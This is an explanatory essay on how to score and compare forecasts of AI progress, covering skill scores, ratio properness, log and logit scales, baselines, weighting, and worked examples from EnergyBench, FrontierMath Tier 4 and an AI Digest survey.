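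The units cancel in the skill score, so hours and minutes give the same result. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (Pohle, Zahn and Lerch, 2026) defines the skill score with expected losses. This version ranks forecasters exactly as their expected losses do, and forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe. The skill score doesn't work with the log score, because switching from hours to minutes adds ln 60, about 4.1, to everyone's log penalty. This leaves the differences between forecasters unchanged but alters every ratio.

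When the baseline is nearly right, a single question can dominate the average percentage gain, as in the AI Digest survey. On its five benchmarks, the median forecast's gain over "no change" averaged 79%. But public concern about technology rose only from about 0.4% of Americans to 0.6%, while the median forecast was 2%. At level 0.5, the median forecast's pinball loss was 0.7 points and the baseline's was 0.1, a gain of −600%. Including this question lowers the average from 79% to −34%.

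A gain can't exceed 100%, but it has no lower limit, so a single question on which little changed can outweigh any number of good forecasts. The −600% is also imprecise because the two published shares were rounded, and the true figure could be anywhere from −350% to −1,350%.

The 2014 load track mostly avoided this problem because it averaged each month's baseline loss over about 700 hours. Last year's load might match this year's almost exactly for an hour, but not for a whole month.

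### Why the ratio need not be proper

Dividing a forecast's loss by the baseline's loss on the same question makes the question's weight depend on the outcome. The weight is 1 divided by the baseline's loss, which is largest when little has changed. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) show in *Properization* that any weight that varies with the outcome makes a proper score improper. Scoring only the milestones that have arrived has the same effect.

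Suppose the record on a benchmark is 60 and the baseline forecast is that it will stay at 60. A forecaster believes there is a 40% chance that the record will be 64 and a 60% chance that it will be 80, so their honest median forecast is 80.

| Reported median | Expected pinball loss | Expected ratio to the baseline's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.8 | 0.48 |
| 80 | 3.2 | 1.60 |

The honest answer scores better on pinball loss, but 64 scores much better on the ratio. Under the ratio, the best report is the median of the reweighted distribution, by a theorem in Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), and here that distribution puts 77% of its probability on 64. A contest scored by the ratio would encourage forecasters to stay close to last year's record, even though AI forecasters have mostly erred by expecting too little progress.

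Adding up losses before dividing reduces the problem. If the forecaster faces four independent questions like this one and the scorer divides the total loss by the baseline's total, answering 80 every time becomes slightly better than answering 64 (expected ratios of 0.65 and 0.67). This also explains an apparent disagreement in the literature. Pohle and colleagues conclude that skill scores give forecasters the right incentives, while *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) calls them strictly speaking improper, though largely unproblematic in practice. The fault hardly matters with thousands of outcomes, because average losses are then close to expected ones, but it is at its worst when each milestone has only one outcome.

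The safest remedy is to fix the divisor before anyone forecasts, for example at the baseline's average loss over the previous three years. Dividing by a constant never changes which report has the lowest expected loss. However, a year of unusually fast progress would then make everyone's scores look bad.

### How EnergyBench combines 22 series

EnergyBench, a live test of energy forecasts that began in October 2026, still uses the baseline's loss on the same days for comparison, but averages carefully (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026). It runs about 40 models every morning, half an hour before Europe's day-ahead power market closes. The models forecast the next day's prices, wind power, solar power and load in six market zones, with one value for each quarter-hour. The baseline forecast is the value at the same time a week earlier.

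For each series, such as Belgian wind, Genov and colleagues add up a model's absolute errors over all its days, then divide by the baseline's total over the same days. Suppose a model's error is 10 on each of two days, while the baseline's is 1 on the first and 39 on the second. The ratio of the totals is 20/40 = 0.5, but the average of the two daily ratios is 5.1, almost entirely because the baseline's error happened to be small on the first day.

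They then combine the ratios for each series with a geometric mean, so halving the error on one series cancels out doubling it on another. The geometric mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1, while the ordinary average is 1.25. The best entry over the first 32 days, a median of several models, had a combined ratio of 0.24.

For the six AI Digest questions, the geometric mean gives a ratio of 0.25, a gain of 75% instead of −34%. But it is too sensitive to lucky hits. If the FrontierMath result had been exactly 40%, the median's loss on that question would have been zero. That would have made the geometric mean zero, a perfect score despite the miss on public concern. With one outcome per series, taking a geometric mean amounts to averaging the logarithms of the losses. Bosse and colleagues show that taking the logarithm after scoring produces an improper score, and overconfident models scored best in their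 simulation. EnergyBench largely avoids this problem because each total covers 96 quarter-hours a day for weeks. An AI survey would need several outcomes per series before it could safely use the method.

Some periods are harder to forecast than others, even with a shared baseline. One model, Timestral, had a ratio of 0.51 over 18 days but 0.44 over the last nine. Average gains therefore aren't a fair way to compare forecasters who answered different AI questions.

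### Standardising and ranking

In its report on the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute gave accuracy in standard deviations, which also removes the units. The scorer subtracts the average loss of all forecasters on a question from each forecaster's loss, then divides the result by the standard deviation of their losses.

A standardised score depends on who else took part. Suppose three medians are 40, 41 and 42, and the outcome is 80. The losses are 20, 19.5 and 19, which become 1.22, 0 and −1.22 standard deviations. Medians of 20, 40 and 60 would have produced the same three standardised scores. In the first case all three forecasts were badly wrong by nearly the same amount, and standardising magnifies a trivial difference. This could easily happen, since the three groups' time-horizon medians in the spring 2026 survey were almost as close together. Standardising can also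 make a proper score improper, because the divisor depends on the outcome.

Ranks ignore the size of the differences between scores. EnergyBench publishes a rank-based rating alongside its error ratios. It compares every pair of models on each day and series, and the model with the lower error wins. The rating assumes that model i beats model j with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ), where pᵢ and pⱼ are the models' strengths, and converts the strengths to the Elo scale used in chess. The best entry is rated 1259 and the baseline 756, which implies that the best entry would win about 95% of their comparisons.

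One model beat the grid operators' wind and solar forecasts in only 44% of games, but its total error was about the same because its losses were narrow. A score that ignores margins leaves out too much for AI milestones, where one large surprise may matter more than several small ones.

Missing forecasts can also distort rankings. Genov and colleagues leave out a model's failed runs and consider this defensible only because they run every model themselves. Forecasters who choose which questions to answer could improve their ranking by skipping the hard ones.

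### Hours or doublings?

Changing the scale before scoring avoids most of these faults. Suppose METR measures a time horizon of 16 hours, and two forecasters gave medians of 8 and 32 hours. They missed by 8 and 16 hours, so their losses are 4 and 8 hours. On a logarithmic scale, both missed by one doubling, so both have a loss of half a doubling.

The log scale measures errors in the growth rate. If ŷ is the forecast, y the outcome, and r̂ and r the average growth rates that they imply over a time t, Bosse and colleagues show that

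|log ŷ − log y| = t × |r̂ − r|

If the record was 4 hours a year earlier and then doubled twice, it reached 16 hours. One forecaster expected one doubling, to 8 hours, and another expected three, to 32 hours. Both misjudged the pace of progress by one doubling. When the errors are scored in hours, however, the forecaster who expected too little progress gets half the other's penalty, because that forecast missed by 8 hours and the other by 16.

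The choice of scale changes which forecaster wins only if the result falls between 16 and 20 hours. Medians of 8 and 32 hours tie at 20 hours when error is measured in hours, and at 16 hours when it is measured in doublings, on a log scale. If the result is 18 hours, the forecaster who said 8 wins in hours but loses in doublings.

Forecasters don't need to change their answers to suit the scale, because the median, or any other quantile, of a distribution is the same forecast in hours or in logarithms. Pinball loss stays proper on any such scale, and Gneiting shows that, under mild conditions, every proper score for a quantile is pinball loss on some such scale. Choosing a proper score for a quantile forecast therefore means choosing a scale.

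Dividing the error by the outcome to get a relative error is improper and rewards low forecasts. In Gneiting's simulation of 100,000 daily asset prices, a statistician who knew the true process and forecast its mean had an average percentage error about 18 times that of a "pessimist" who always forecast 0.05.

Epidemics, like time horizons, can grow exponentially. Bosse and colleagues rescored seven models' forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European countries on a log scale. In raw counts, the worst penalties came from forecasts that kept rising after an epidemic had peaked. On the log scale, missing the start of a wave counted for much more than it did in raw counts. The rankings of several models changed, although the combined forecast of all the teams stayed first. Losses in raw counts grew almost in proportion to the size of the forecast, so the log scale made large and small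 outbreaks count about equally.

The same pattern would distort a series of time-horizon questions. A forecaster who is always too low by a factor of two misses by 2 hours when the result is 4 hours and by 16 hours when it is 32. If errors were scored in hours, the 32-hour question would dominate the average. METR's measurement errors are also roughly proportional to the horizon, which is another reason to use logarithms.

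Doublings are better than hours for judging who understands the pace of progress. But someone who cares about the total amount of work AI can take over might prefer hours. Bracher and colleagues made a similar case for scoring outbreak forecasts in raw counts, arguing that these scores rightly draw attention to the largest outbreaks, where most people are ill.

Zero has no logarithm, so to use the log scale Bosse and colleagues add a small constant a to every forecast and outcome, which they say makes little difference to values above 5a. A common unit also doesn't make questions equally hard. The AI Digest forecasters missed AI companies' revenue by 0.9 doublings and public concern by 1.7, but these companies' revenue routinely doubles in a year, and public concern might not.

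### When a benchmark is nearly full

A percentage score can't keep doubling, because it can't exceed 100%. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, was about 5% in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) by the Chinese outlet QbitAI (量子位). By then, AI had solved every problem at least once.

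The usual scale for such percentages is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success:

logit(p) = ln [p / (1 − p)]

The table adds three intermediate scores, which Epoch AI published in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Result | Score | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Best score in July 2025 | 5% | −2.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | −1.9 |
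| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | −0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 3.7 |

Near 100%, a large difference in capability makes only a small difference in percentage points. A model that fails one problem in 100 fails a tenth as often as one that fails one in ten, but it scores only 9 points higher. Suppose three forecasters had given medians of 38%, 90% and 99% for September 2026. Their losses at level 0.5 would be 29.8, 3.8 and 0.7 points, or 2.09, 0.75 and 0.45 on the logit scale. The 90% forecast's loss would be 13% of the 38% forecast's loss when measured in points, but 36% on the logit scale.

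However, the logit scale magnifies noise near 0% and 100%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a set of 43 problems, two of them public, so a score of 97.6% means solving 40 of the 41 private ones. Moving from 39 solved problems to 40 adds 0.72 to the logit, while moving from 20 to 21 adds 0.10. One flawed problem therefore shifts the logit about seven times as much near the top as in the middle, and in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. At 41 out of 41, the logit would be infinite. Adding half a problem to both the solved and unsolved counts, for forecasts as well as outcomes, keeps it finite.

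Rescaling scores cannot recover differences that a saturated benchmark fails to measure. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AIs on 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four solved none. A forecaster would learn almost nothing from Tier 4 about the gap between Astra and a stronger model, or from the new test about the gaps among the other four. Indexes that combine many benchmarks stay informative for longer. According to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, the Epoch Capabilities Index still separates Astra (166) from Claude Fable 5.1 (164) and GPT-5.6 Sol (162). But Fable ranks above Astra on software engineering alone, so a forecast of the index is less specific than a forecast of a single benchmark.

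Forecasting the date when a benchmark will reach a given score is often the better alternative. Suppose one person expected Tier 4 to pass 90% in December 2025 and another expected August 2026. Both might have forecast a score of nearly 100% for September 2026 and received nearly the same loss. If the benchmark passed 90% in September, the first person's date was nine months too early and the second's was one month too early. Dates also give every benchmark the same unit, though distant milestones will dominate an average error measured in years, and a scorer has to decide how to treat milestones that haven't been reached yet.

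### Which baseline is fair when progress is fast?

Tier 4 also shows how much a gain depends on the baseline. Suppose that in March 2026, when the best score was 38%, someone forecast a median of 75% for September. Four simple rules could have served as the baseline. Each trend below runs through the scores of July 2025 and March 2026.

| Baseline | Forecast for September 2026 | Loss at level 0.5 | Gain of the 75% forecast |
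|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 38% | 29.8 | 62% |
| Linear trend | 63% | 17.3 | 35% |
| Straight line in logits | 79% | 9.3 | −22% |
| Exponential trend, capped at 100% | 100% | 1.2 | −842% |

The last value is too easy to beat when a benchmark is moving this fast. The exponential trend did best here only because its forecast was capped at 100%. Without the cap, the forecast would have been about 174%. With it, the forecast would have been 100% for any benchmark rising this steeply, including one that then stalled, as SWE-bench Verified did in 2025. Part of the jump in September may have come from the corrected problems, which no one could have predicted from a trend.

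A reasonable default baseline is a straight line on the scale used for scoring, which means an exponential trend for time horizons and a linear trend in the logit for percentages. If a time horizon has risen from 1 hour to 4 hours in 14 months, the forecast for 14 months later is 4 hours if the last value is repeated, 7 hours with a linear trend and 16 hours with an exponential trend. The organisers should state the rule, including the dates it is fitted to, before the forecasts are due. They should also give the baseline a realistic spread, which the 2014 load baseline lacked.

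A weak baseline can still serve as a common unit. Genov and colleagues use last week's value as their baseline for wind, though they call it weak. Forecasting the usual value for the time of day and season gives 37% less error than the baseline on wind, but 84% more on load. A 30% gain on one kind of question therefore may not reflect the same skill as a 30% gain on another. For AI forecasts, gains over a "no change" baseline and gains over a trend baseline should be reported in separate columns.

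The gains also need intervals. In an example from Pohle and colleagues, one economic model beat another by 15% at the shortest horizon, and allowing for related errors roughly doubled the width of that gain's interval. Reporting several gains at once requires even wider intervals. With five benchmarks, the simplest correction makes each 90% interval 41% wider, so that all five intervals should contain their true gains at least 90% of the time.

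### Should later questions count for more?

The 2014 competition could use rising weights to reward improvement because teams faced the same kind of task every month and saw each month's results before the next. An annual AI survey could do the same if it scored each round before the next began.

In most AI surveys, though, forecasters answer every question on the same day, and the later questions are those with later deadlines. Forecasters can't learn between questions, so giving the later ones more weight would reward long-range forecasting instead of improvement. Long-range forecasting may be worth rewarding, but the organisers should say that this is their aim and choose the weights for it.

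Unequal weights also reduce the effective number of questions, which is already small. If outcomes are independent and equally noisy, that number is (Σw)²/Σw². For five yearly rounds with weights from 1 to 5, it is 225/55, or about 4.1. Weighting later years more heavily is a bigger problem on a scale where their losses are already larger. If time horizons double every seven months and a forecaster's relative errors stay the same, the fifth year's loss in hours is about 116 times the first year's. Weights from 1 to 5 would raise that to 580 times, and the fifth year would make up about three quarters of the total loss. On a log scale with equal weights, each year would count the same.
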